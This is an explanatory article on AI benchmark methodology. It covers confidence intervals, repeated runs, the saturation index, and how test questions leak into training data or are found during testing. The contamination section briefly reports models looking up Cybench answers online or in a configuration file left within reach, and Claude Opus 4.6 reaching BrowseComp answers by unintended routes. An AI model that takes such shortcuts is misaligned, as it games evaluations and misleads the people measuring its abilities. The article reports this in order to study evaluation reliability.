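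The formula is also unreliable for small tests. If a model solves all 20 items on a test, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model were certain never to fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of various sizes and checked how often the usual intervals contained the true value. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they contained it even less often. Clustered and paired versions of the method also failed on small tests.

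Bowyer and colleagues recommend other intervals that are almost as easy to calculate. For a single score, they suggest either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. For 20 correct answers out of 20, both have a lower limit of about 84%. With several thousand independent items, the choice of method makes little difference.

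### Solving an item once and solving it every time

If a model answers the same item several times, the tester has to decide what counts as success. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of solving an item on each independent attempt. Its chance of solving the item at least once in four attempts, called pass@4, is 1 − 0.3⁴, or 99%. Its chance of solving it all four times, called pass^4, is 0.7⁴, or 24%.

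The 99% supports the claim that the model can solve the item, and it suits a user who can easily recognise a correct answer, such as a programmer with good automatic checks. For a company that wants the model to handle refunds without supervision, the 24% matters more because it indicates how dependable the model is.

A model's average score isn't enough to calculate how often it will solve a task at least once, or every time, in several attempts, because some tasks are much harder than others. In one set-up that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% all five times. With a 34.4% chance on every task, those last two figures would have been 88% and 0.5%. The actual figures were closer together because the model could solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

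The original version of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* had 50 very difficult, research-level mathematics problems. Two were public, and Epoch AI tested models on the other 48. It ran OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro twice, once by hand in the ChatGPT web app and once with its own harness. The model solved six problems (13%) in each run and eight (17%) across the two, so it solved four in both runs and four in only one.

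GPT-5 Pro scored 13% in both runs, but half of the problems it solved in either run were ones it failed in the other. Some of this difference may have arisen because the web app and Epoch AI's harness gave the model different instructions and tools.

The score of 13%, or six of 48 problems, was a record at the time, one problem ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Epoch AI noted that the lead was not statistically significant. The Wilson interval for the score runs from about 6% to 25%.

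### Why more runs cannot replace more items

Repeated runs reduce only part of the uncertainty. If a tester runs N items R times each, the variance of the average score is

(variance between items + variance within items/R)/N

Scores vary between items because some items are harder for the model than others, and within items because the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails the same item. A larger R shrinks only the second term, while a larger N shrinks both.

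Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both terms by running 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, so further runs on those problems would have added little information. Even an unlimited number of runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. About 34 more problems, run once each, would have narrowed the median model's interval as much as unlimited runs of the original 99.

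The interval is also easy to miscalculate. Running a model five times on 99 problems gives 495 results, but they are not independent, because the five results for one problem are as closely related as questions about one passage. Zhou and colleagues found that treating them as independent made the interval about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on their leaderboard were too close to rank, even after five runs each.

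These results differ from Wang's finding that averaging many answers helps a lot, mainly because Wang compared pairs of models on the same items. This removes much of the variance between items, so the randomness of each model's answers makes up more of what remains. Zhou and colleagues also used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, and repeated runs would probably help more at a higher one. However many answers are averaged, only more items will reduce the uncertainty that comes from one model happening to suit the chosen items better than another.

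Once models can solve some of the items on a test, a lead of one or two items could easily be luck, however hard the items are. Some designers use only a few items because each one is very hard. Wang accepts this reasoning in extreme cases, such as when a model solves a famous open problem and no second example is needed.

Unrepresentative items are a worse problem than too few items, because the standard error doesn't reflect whether items are representative. Suppose all 500 items in the travel-planning test are about weekday trains. A tester could run them a thousand times, or add 5,000 more of the same sort, and get an extremely precise score for weekday trains. If the model can't read a night-bus timetable, that score will still overstate how well it can help a traveller who needs a night bus, and the narrow confidence interval will make the score look trustworthy.

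## When does a benchmark stop telling the best models apart?

MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from school mathematics contests. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 99.2% on it and Claude Opus 4 scored 98.2%, a gap of about five problems. Even if o3 solved every problem Claude Opus 4 did plus five more, its lead could be luck. If the models were equally good, each of those five problems would be a coin toss, and one model or the other would win all five about one time in 16. Three other leading models scored in the same range, so MATH-500 couldn't show which of the five was best.

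Other cases are harder to judge. In May 2026, *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* described GPQA Diamond as still useful, while Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated".

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) try to settle such disagreements by defining a numerical saturation index. They calculate it for 60 benchmarks and look for properties that the saturated ones share. The MATH-500 scores above come from their data.

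### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if the top models are statistically alike and the best score is close to the highest the benchmark allows. If the top models are alike but there is still room for higher scores, the benchmark has stagnated.

LiveBench, a test whose questions change regularly, is an example of stagnation. The five best models all scored about 79%, within 1.1 points of each other. A better model could still score much higher, whereas on MATH-500 it could gain less than a point.

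Benchmark scores that have stagnated can rise again when developers find a new way to build models. Akhtar and Reuel's June 2026 slides on *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as an example. Retiring it while models were stuck would have meant losing a test that later became informative again.

Under this definition, a benchmark isn't saturated just because models reach human level. Many benchmarks have no good human score to compare with, and models that all outperform people can still differ from each other.

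A benchmark's ceiling is often unclear. Wrong answer keys can put it below 100%, and usually nobody knows how many keys are wrong. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) estimates ceilings by fitting S-shaped curves to the record scores on each benchmark over time. The curves level off at 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond. These estimates are rough because each curve is fitted to only seven or eight record scores. For MMLU, a straight line fits almost as well. For the programming test HumanEval, the same method gives an impossible ceiling of 104%.

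Akhtar and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the best score so far as the ceiling. This makes the index easy to calculate from any leaderboard, but it puts the top model at the ceiling by definition. The index therefore measures only how close the top models' scores are, and can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench gets 0.99 out of 1, higher than MATH-500's 0.92.

### Calculating the saturation index

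The index compares the gap between the scores of the first- and fifth-ranked models, s₁ and s₅, with the standard error of that gap. Scores are written as proportions, and n is the number of items.

The calculation starts by replacing n with a much smaller "effective" number of items:

n_eff = √n

The standard error of the gap is then

SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅)/n_eff)

This is the formula for two models that took separate tests, with n_eff in place of n. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives R, and the last step turns R into a number between 0 and 1:

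R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

index = exp(−R²)

If the first and fifth models are tied, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high when the index is at least 0.9, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3, low from 0.01, and very low below 0.01.

Suppose the best model gets 80.9% on a 500-item test and the fifth gets 76%. The effective number of items is √500, or about 22.4. The terms s(1 − s) for the two scores are 0.155 and 0.182, so the standard error is √(0.337/22.4), or 12.3 points. The 4.9-point gap is 0.40 standard errors. The index is therefore exp(−0.16), or about 0.85, which counts as highly saturated.

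With all 500 items in the formula, the standard error is only 2.6 points. The gap between the same scores is now 1.89 standard errors, and the index is about 0.03, which counts as low saturation.

Neither answer quite matches an ordinary significance test. A 4.9-point gap would fall just short of significance at the 95% level if the models had been scored on separate tests. But they were scored on the same test, and by Wang's rule of thumb in the previous section, the standard error of a paired difference is about that of one model's score, or 1.8 points here. The best model is therefore probably better than the fifth, even though the index groups this test with those that can barely separate models.

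### Why the effective number of items matters so much

Akhtar and colleagues shrink n to its square root to keep the size of a test from influencing the result too much. Some adjustment seems reasonable, because leaderboards often combine scores from different prompts and harnesses, and the ordinary standard error leaves out this variation. But nobody has measured the variation and found that it justifies a square root. The adjustment makes the standard error 4.7 times larger for a 500-item test and 7.1 times larger for a 2,500-item test, though there is no obvious reason why differences between harnesses should matter more on a longer test.

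Akhtar and colleagues give the numbers for five benchmarks in detail, so the index can be recalculated with every item counted:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Index with all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 (high) | below 0.001 (very low) |
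| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 (moderate) | below 0.001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 (low) | below 0.001 (very low) |

All five change bins, but their order from most to least saturated stays the same. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the 3.9-point gap between the first and fifth models is 2.9 ordinary standard errors. Most researchers would accept that as evidence that the first model is better, but the test is highly saturated according to the published index.

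Counting every item wouldn't fix the index, because the bins would then be too strict. Suppose five equally good models take a test and their errors are independent. On average, chance alone puts the top score about 1.6 standard errors above the bottom one. With all items counted, that gap gives an index of 0.07, so a test that had failed to separate five equally good models would usually be classed as having low saturation. With the square root and 500 items, the same gap gives a more sensible 0.89.

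The index also cannot be calculated when saturation is complete. If the top five models all score 100%, the gap and its standard error are both zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined.

### How many benchmarks are saturated?

To choose their 60 benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues went through 61 reports that developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba released between January 2022 and November 2025. The developers used 190 benchmarks in these reports. The team kept text-only ones that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and usable leaderboards, then added others, such as tests in several languages, to fill gaps. Twenty-three researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark.

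Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. This "nearly half" is the study's best-known result, but it depends on the square root and on where the bins begin, and it includes stagnated benchmarks as well as saturated ones. The count supports the claim that leading models often score very close together on widely used tests, but not the claim that 48% of benchmarks, rather than 20% or 70%, have stopped being useful. The order of the benchmarks may be more reliable, since the five in the table kept the same order when every item was counted. If so, the index is better for deciding which tests to check first than which to drop.

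The leaderboards behind the index are another source of error. Many are out of date or disagree with each other. Developers also stop reporting scores on old tests, so newer models may never appear on those tests' leaderboards. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500. A missing score doesn't prove that a test is saturated, because a developer may have left it out to save money or to look better.

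The records also have some mistakes. One example lists 564 items for GPQA Diamond, which has 198. The top five scores ranged from 82.9% to 87.7%, which gives an index of 0.80 with the wrong item count and 0.88 with the right one. Both count as high, so the mistake does little harm here.

### Which benchmarks saturate?

Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. The trend wasn't statistically significant, and it is small considering how much models improved over those years. The figure for young benchmarks is more striking because it shows that the best models often become hard to tell apart within two years.

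Akhtar and colleagues attribute the effect of age to exposure. Developers keep adjusting their models to do well on the same targets, and test questions have more time to get into training data. This is plausible, but older tests were also usually written for weaker models, so they could saturate without exposure because models got better.

Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because more items can reveal smaller differences, but also because the index formula includes test size. In the worked example, scores of 80.9% and 76% gave an index of 0.85 with 500 items. With 5,000 items, the same scores would give 0.60, moving the test from high to moderate saturation. A regression of the index on size will therefore tend to find an effect even if larger tests are no better in any other way. The study's regression explained 88% of the variation between benchmarks, which is a lot for 60 data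 points and so many properties. Some of that fit may come from including size in the index or from overfitting.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, were among those that had lasted well. But the crowdsourced tests were older on average, so it is hard to separate the effect of authorship from that of age. Experts also tend to write harder questions. If difficulty explains the difference, hard questions written by non-experts could work just as well.

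Several properties that designers often rely on had no detectable effect:

- **Secrecy.** Tests with private items were about as saturated as public ones.
- **Answer format.** The study found no meaningful difference between 28 tests with fixed options and 31 that required models to write an answer.
- **Templates.** Fourteen tests built their questions from templates, such as "What is the capital of ...?" with different countries filled in. Their saturation didn't differ significantly from that of the other 46.
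- **Language.** English-only tests were more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average.
- **Popularity.** Frequently cited tests were more saturated, but the relationship was no longer significant after the researchers took age into account.

Akhtar and Reuel's slides present the results for secrecy, format, language and popularity as "myth busting", which is too strong, especially for secrecy. The study compared only eight private benchmarks with 52 public ones. If secrecy halved the rate of saturation from 48% to 24%, we would expect about two of the eight private benchmarks to be saturated instead of four, and chance could easily produce that difference. The study therefore can't rule out a large benefit. Secrecy is also meant to keep answers out of training data. Even a saturated secret test, on which every model scores 99%, gives more believable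 scores than a leaked one.

The data are also observational, and properties such as being private or expert-written tend to occur together. For example, the 40 benchmarks with known faults were more saturated than the 20 without, but they were also nearly two years older. Models may have exploited the faults, researchers may have had more time to find faults in the older benchmarks, or designers may have become more careful.

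### Measuring the spread of all models

Krakauer uses a simpler measure, the standard deviation of scores among models released at about the same time. As the standard deviation approaches zero, the benchmark saturates. In practice, he treats a benchmark as unable to separate models once they score above 90%.

This measure can disagree with the saturation index in both directions. Suppose five large models all score 90% on a test, and five small ones released in the same months all score 50%. The standard deviation is 20 points, so the test seems to separate models well, but it can't distinguish between the large models. The index uses only the top five scores and equals 1. Suppose instead that a test has 10,000 items and the leading models score between 97% and 98%. The standard deviation is tiny, but the one-point gap between first and last is more than four ordinary standard errors, so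 it is probably real.

*Benchmark^2* (2026) also uses the spread of scores. Its discriminability score divides the standard deviation by the mean, then multiplies this ratio by the square root of the share of model pairs that are more than two points apart. A score above 0.4 counts as good and one below 0.2 as poor. Getting above 0.4 requires a standard deviation of more than 40% of the mean, which is 32 points if the models average 80%. Only a mixture of very strong and very weak models could have that much spread.

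*Signal and Noise* (2025) measures spread as the range of the models' scores divided by their mean, then divides that spread by the noise, or chance error, in the scores. This ratio predicted better than spread or noise alone whether a choice developers made by testing small models would also be right for large ones.

These measures suit different users. A developer training small models for phones needs a test that separates small models, and MMLU may still do that well. Someone choosing between the five best models in the world needs to know how much those five differ, and a measure that includes weak models can show large gaps even when the top five score the same.

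### When bunched scores mean mastery

A test that can't separate the best models isn't always a problem. An airline wants all its pilots to pass the test on landing in fog, and would worry if their results varied widely. Akhtar and colleagues similarly say that saturation can be a sign of real progress if the benchmark is valid and covers a clearly defined ability. Saturation is misleading if the models still differ in ways that matter but the test is too small, too narrow or too noisy to show it.

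The index can't distinguish these cases. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) makes this objection, noting that comparing leaderboard scores doesn't show what in the dataset caused the saturation.

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in one benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard. Each of its 45 tasks gives a model the code and data from a published paper and asks it to reproduce a result. After a model using Anthropic's Claude Code harness scored close to the ceiling, the team reviewed records of models' attempts. They found 15 tasks with errors, such as wrong reference answers, and 20 with shortcuts, such as a file that already contained the answer. Weaker models had rarely got far enough in the tasks to encounter these problems.

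At that point, the high scores could have come mostly from shortcuts. Nadgir and colleagues corrected or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, leaving 39 tasks. The best model still scored 100% and the next best 97.4%. They also wrote a separate test of 19 tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics, which the original test had not covered. The top five models were again too close to separate, and two of them solved every task.

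This is fairly good evidence of mastery, because the scores stayed high after both the repairs and the change of field. But the tests are small, so even for a model that solves all 19 tasks, the 95% interval goes down to 83%. All the original tasks also came from papers whose code somebody had already run, which isn't true of many papers that a scientist might want to check.

Even on the repaired test, systems with the same score differed in cost or in which tasks they solved. GPT-5.3-Codex and a version of GPT-5.4 both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two harnesses, but it solved 12 of the 39 tasks with only one of them. A laboratory that considers these differences as well as accuracy could save a lot of money or solve tasks that it otherwise couldn't.

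The likely meaning of bunched scores also depends on the type of task. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applied the saturation index to tests of coding, mathematics, question answering and writing. The best scores on the saturated mathematics tests were nearly perfect. All but one of the writing tests were highly saturated, but the best score on most of them was well below the maximum.

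Majumdar attributes this to a ceiling set by the task itself. A proof is either valid or not, so a good enough model can always get full marks. But if a prompt for a story doesn't mention the ending, and one reader wants a sad ending while another wants a happy one, no single story will please both. More information about the reader would help in some cases, but in others there is no fixed right answer. Such a ceiling could explain the results for writing, but so could noisy grading, or stagnation if current models share the same weaknesses in writing. A designer could investigate by asking people to grade stories by excellent human authors under the same rules. If those stories also got middling marks, the problem would lie in the task or the grading.

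### Using the outputs after the scores have bunched

If one model goes straight to the answer and another tries four bad ideas before reaching it, both score 1, and the difference between them is lost. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a team from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions tested whether the full outputs could still show which model was stronger.

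They simulated saturation using older models and existing tests of science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, they picked out the easy items, which the three best models from the previous half-year had all solved. They then tried to predict how well newer models would do on the harder items, using only those models' correct solutions to the easy ones. Accuracy on the easy items could not help, because every solution they used was correct.

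The best method was to have a judge model compare two solutions at a time and pick out the one from the more capable model. Its average squared error was 5.3 times smaller than that of a baseline that predicted the previous models' average for every new model. Methods based on the length and style of the solutions, or on grading them one at a time, weren't significantly better than the baseline.

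The comparisons worked much less well when the team repeated the experiment on earlier periods. For science and mathematics, they failed to beat the baseline in four of ten periods. Judge models from late 2024 underestimated the first models trained to reason at length, which appeared in early 2025. The method also needs the models' written reasoning. Without it, the error more than tripled in coding, cybersecurity and science. Some developers show users only a summary of that reasoning, so outsiders would have trouble using the method on many of the leading models that saturated benchmarks can't separate.

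## How do test questions reach training data, and do fresh or secret questions prevent it?

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that researchers gave ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, one problem from the programming test HumanEval. The model solved it, then produced the next four problems in the test, in order and word for word, along with the official solutions. Its output included a misspelling from the original, "examble".

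Over many runs, one model wrote out 96% of HumanEval's 164 problems with their official solutions, probably because the test was in its training data. Its 100% score on HumanEval is therefore very weak evidence that it can program.

The effect of contamination on a score depends on what share of the items leaked and how much the leak helps with each. Suppose 20% of the items leaked, and a model solves 90% of those and 50% of the rest. Its score is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50%, or 58%. If the leaked items are as hard as the others, it would have scored 50% without the leak.

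A tester who knew which questions had leaked could drop them and get a score of 50%. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* instead counts them as wrong, which would give 40%. Scored this way, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.2 to 68.6, and it drops from first to last among four models. This probably understates ERNIE's ability, because it could presumably have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. But any undetected leaks would still inflate the lower score.

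### Routes into the training data

Models learn from text that developers collect from the web, and most public tests are on the web. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), new benchmarks soon spread to other repositories, forums and datasets. A developer who excludes the benchmark's own page will still collect those copies.

An answer can leak even if nobody copies the question. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) mentions blog posts, teaching materials and written-up solutions. Tests made from old contests are especially at risk, because contestants like to explain how they solved the problems, sometimes years later.

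Questions can also enter training data after the web crawl, when developers train a model on smaller collections of exercises. Olmo 3's developers publish its training data, so other researchers can search it for test questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found at least 49.5% of the logic-puzzle test ZebraLogic word for word in one of Olmo 3's exercise collections. Olmo's developers had been reporting ZebraLogic scores and have since fixed the mistake.

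Older models write some of these exercises, and a model that has memorised a test question may include a version of it. The new model can then learn the question without training on the test itself. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that such versions can remain after a developer has removed every exact copy. Even tests that people must ask permission to download can leak this way.

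Testing a model can leak the questions, because most leading models run on their developers' computers. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had to send their secret test, GSM1k, to several companies to use it. They believed companies don't usually train on such requests, but kept some questions in reserve in case they were wrong.

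### Looking up answers during the test

A model that can search the web may find an answer even if the test came out after its training ended. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found models looking up answers on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions. Solving a challenge reveals a secret string, but some models found the string in a walkthrough posted online. CAISI identified three cases for OpenAI's GPT-5, one for its older model o3, and none for nine other models. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that more capable models are better at finding leaked answers. On one occasion, models found a Cybench answer without the internet, in a configuration file that CAISI had left within reach.

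Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three search tools from the company Perplexity. On Humanity's Last Exam, the tools retrieved a copy of the test with its answers for about 3.4% of questions. Blocking Hugging Face, which hosted the copies, lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15%. This is only about half a point on the whole exam, because so few questions were affected. The effect could be larger, because the check covered only one website.

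Old medical exams are more exposed, since exam-preparation sites have copied them for years. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a search agent could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions they used from MedMCQA, a medical test, and got about 95% of those right. They estimate that leaks inflated scores by up to 4% on the tests they studied. This estimate assumes that questions with and without leaked answers were equally difficult, which may not be true.

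A model that finds a leaked answer may be able to answer correctly without it. Anthropic corrected a score for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, after flagging 11 answers that the model reached in unintended ways. With the leaks blocked, the model still got eight of the 11 right, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

### How much does seeing a question help?

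Researchers can measure the effect of a leak by deliberately adding test questions to training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 contest problems. Scores changed little with ten or fewer copies but jumped at about 100.

These models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics. Rewording the problems or changing the numbers reduced their accuracy to almost zero. For heavily contaminated models, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 also cut the score by a factor of up to 40, probably because one badly sampled token can disrupt a solution that the model has only memorised.

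Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, found that a leak can still help a model despite rewording. Singh wrote 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible values to fill in. The correct value depended on an invented fact that appeared nowhere in the task, so a model that hadn't seen the fact could only guess. Singh trained one version of each model on the facts for half the tasks and another on the facts for the other half, so for every task one version had seen the relevant fact and the other hadn't.

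Accuracy started at about 25%, the level of guessing. Seeing the facts raised it by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. The gains were about the same when Singh reworded the tasks, and were still 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh also changed the layout of the data or code.

The two experiments probably had different results because they leaked different things. Schaeffer and colleagues' tiny models had to reproduce long solutions, and new wording was enough to disrupt their recall. Singh's larger models had to remember only one short fact, which stayed true in every version of the task.

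We can't use either experiment to work out how many points to subtract from a real model's score. Singh repeated each fact 64 times in training and chose tasks that no model could solve by reasoning. A strong model that already solves 95% of a test can gain at most 5 points from a leak.

### Where does practice become contamination?

One task in MBPP, a test of basic programming, is to flatten a nested list, for example by turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. Spiesberger and colleagues found that Olmo 3's training data contains a function that does this. Whoever wrote the function need not have copied it from the test, since flattening a list is a common exercise. Most people would want a programming model to have learned it.

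Spiesberger and colleagues call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item, even if the two share no wording. They searched all the data from Olmo 3's later training and a 1% sample from its first stage. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP task and for 76% of the problems they checked from the contest site CodeForces.

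They then trained models on near-copies of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Olmo 3's accuracy rose about 20 points on that half and about as much on the other half, whose answers the near-copies couldn't have revealed. With only 4 near-copies per 10,000 training examples, which the team estimated was a realistic rate, accuracy on the other half still rose 10 to 11 points.

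The training didn't help on TrueDetective, a different test built on mystery stories. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly got better at MuSR and not much better at general reasoning. That is plausible, but TrueDetective is a weak check. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, and guessing gets about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show any improvement. The team found nothing like MuSR in the parts of Olmo 3's real training data that they searched. The experiment therefore shows that near-copies can inflate a MuSR score, but not that they inflated Olmo 3's actual score.

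Researchers disagree about whether such training counts as contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses "benchleaking" only for cases in which the test's own items enter training, and "benchmaxxing" for writing similar exercises or tuning a model to a test's answer format. Spiesberger and colleagues would count some of those exercises as contamination too.

The disagreement is hard to settle because the answer depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score, as with the coached pupils that Cronbach and Meehl discuss. A company can train a model on thousands of list-flattening exercises and truthfully report that the model is good at them, but the score is weak evidence that the model is a good software engineer.

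### What each detection method misses

Developers can search their training data for passages that match the test, but outsiders rarely can. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words, and for GPT-4, shared runs of 50 characters. This method catches exact copies but few rewritten ones. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several developers' filters to the semantic duplicates they had found, and no filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates for CodeForces or 0.3% for MBPP.

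Some designers put a long random string, called a canary, in every file of a test. Developers can then discard any document that contains the string. If a model can complete the string, it has almost certainly seen one of the files. But someone who pastes a question into a forum will probably leave the string out, and then it offers no protection.

Outsiders can also check whether a model recites test questions from memory, as the researchers did with ERNIE. They counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the correct answer. Such a match is usually strong evidence of a leak, but a lack of matches is weak evidence that a test is clean, since a model can learn from a question without being able to recite it.

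Even an exact match doesn't prove that a model saw the question in training. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ by one word. In one pair, Sarah is a better surgeon than Maria, and the model has to say who got the easier cases or, in the second sentence, the harder ones. A model given one sentence can easily write the other. All four models in the study reproduced 13 to 14% of WinoGrande, including two that showed very little leakage on most other tests.

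In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) detect memorised text without needing the model to recite it. A model usually predicts unfamiliar text better after reading similar documents. If it has memorised the text, the extra documents help less and can even make its predictions worse. In one example, the extra documents improved a model's predictions at 10 places in a new patent and worsened them at one. In a patent from its training data, they improved predictions at two places and worsened them at 11.

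On 11 open models with known training data, the method scored 0.95 at separating datasets the models were trained on from ones they weren't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A method based on word-for-word continuation scored 0.73. But the datasets the models weren't trained on were all newer than the models, so differences in topic or style may have made the two groups easier to separate. Lau and colleagues describe their results on commercial models as mainly exploratory.

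Another approach is to alter the items and see whether scores fall. DeepSWE is a coding test from the company Datacurve, unrelated to the model DeepSWE-preview. Its designers wrote 113 tasks from scratch, so there was no published solution for a model to retrieve (Shi, 2026, *DeepSWE*). A later test, MaxxBench, uses 89 of these tasks with altered requirements or starting code. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% on the original tasks and 68.0% on the altered ones, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%.

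These drops could mean that the models had learned the original tasks, or that developers had tuned the models to similar tasks. The alterations may also have made the tasks harder. Testing a model that had certainly never seen either version would help to check this, because its score should fall only if the altered tasks are harder.

Researchers can also compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training data ends. If it does much better on the older questions, they may have leaked into its training data. But the newer questions may be harder, and developers don't always reveal when their data ends.

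### GSM1k and the problem of equal difficulty

GSM1k shows how much work a fair comparison takes. By 2024, the best models scored over 95% on GSM8K, a public test of school arithmetic, and many people suspected that its questions had leaked into training data. To build GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues paid people to write new problems of the same kind without help from any language model. They matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to GSM8K's, and kept 1,205 of the 2,108 problems they started with.

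They then checked that the two tests were equally hard. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones. Two models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both tests.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new test, and models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to drop more. The leading models showed little or no drop, but they may still have seen GSM8K. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that strong models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them.

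Even the models with large drops in score could do some arithmetic. Microsoft's small model Phi-2 scored 6% lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of the problems.

### New questions on a schedule

If a model's training data ends in March, a question that first appears in May can't be in it. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench rely on this. As Singh describes them, LiveBench regularly adds questions from recent sources, and LiveCodeBench keeps collecting new programming problems. SWE-rebench similarly uses recently reported faults in open-source software.

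The protection is temporary, because once the May questions are public, they can enter the training data of a model released in the autumn. The writer of a new question may also unknowingly repeat one that has been online for years. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have semantic duplicates.

Frequent updates also make scores noisier if each batch is small. If a model gets half of 50 new questions right, its score has a standard error of 7 percentage points. Designers can combine several months of questions to reduce the error, but then some are older and more likely to have leaked.

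Difficulty can also change from one set of questions to the next. If a model solves 60% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones, it scores 40% when half the spring problems are easy. If three-quarters of the summer problems are easy, the unchanged model scores 50% and appears to have improved by 10 points.

Designers can check whether question difficulty is drifting by running an old model on each new batch. But if the model's score falls, the new questions may be harder, or the model may have trained on the old ones. GSM1k's designers avoided this problem by testing human solvers, as well as models that predated the leak. Repeating those tests every month would be expensive.

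### Questions written by programs

A program could produce endless versions of the train question from the first section by changing the departure time, journey length and meeting time, and could calculate the answer to each. No version would need to appear twice, so memorising old answers wouldn't help.

GSM-Symbolic, which Apple researchers released in 2024, applied this idea to GSM8K by turning its questions into templates with changeable names and numbers. The experiment with MATH suggests that new numbers work well against pure memorisation, since they eliminated the gains of even heavily contaminated models.

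Questions generated from a template work less well against a model that has learned the template. In Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments, training on half of ZebraLogic raised accuracy by 11.5 points on that half and 6.5 points on the puzzles the model hadn't seen. New puzzles from the same template would probably have shown a similar gain. Zhang and colleagues also point out that changing the numbers covers only a tiny part of the range of possible problems. For example, a thousand versions of the train question wouldn't test whether a model can plan a trip with two changes and a ferry.

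The method also works only where a program can reliably calculate the answer, so it suits arithmetic and logic puzzles much better than medical advice. Changing the numbers can alter the difficulty, since adding 2 hours to 14:00 is easier than adding 2 hours 25 minutes to 14:50.

### Questions written to defeat a model

Researchers at Facebook and several universities launched Dynabench in 2020. People wrote questions while a model tried to answer them. If the model got a question wrong and other people agreed on the right answer, the question went into the test. When a better model became available, people could start another round against it.

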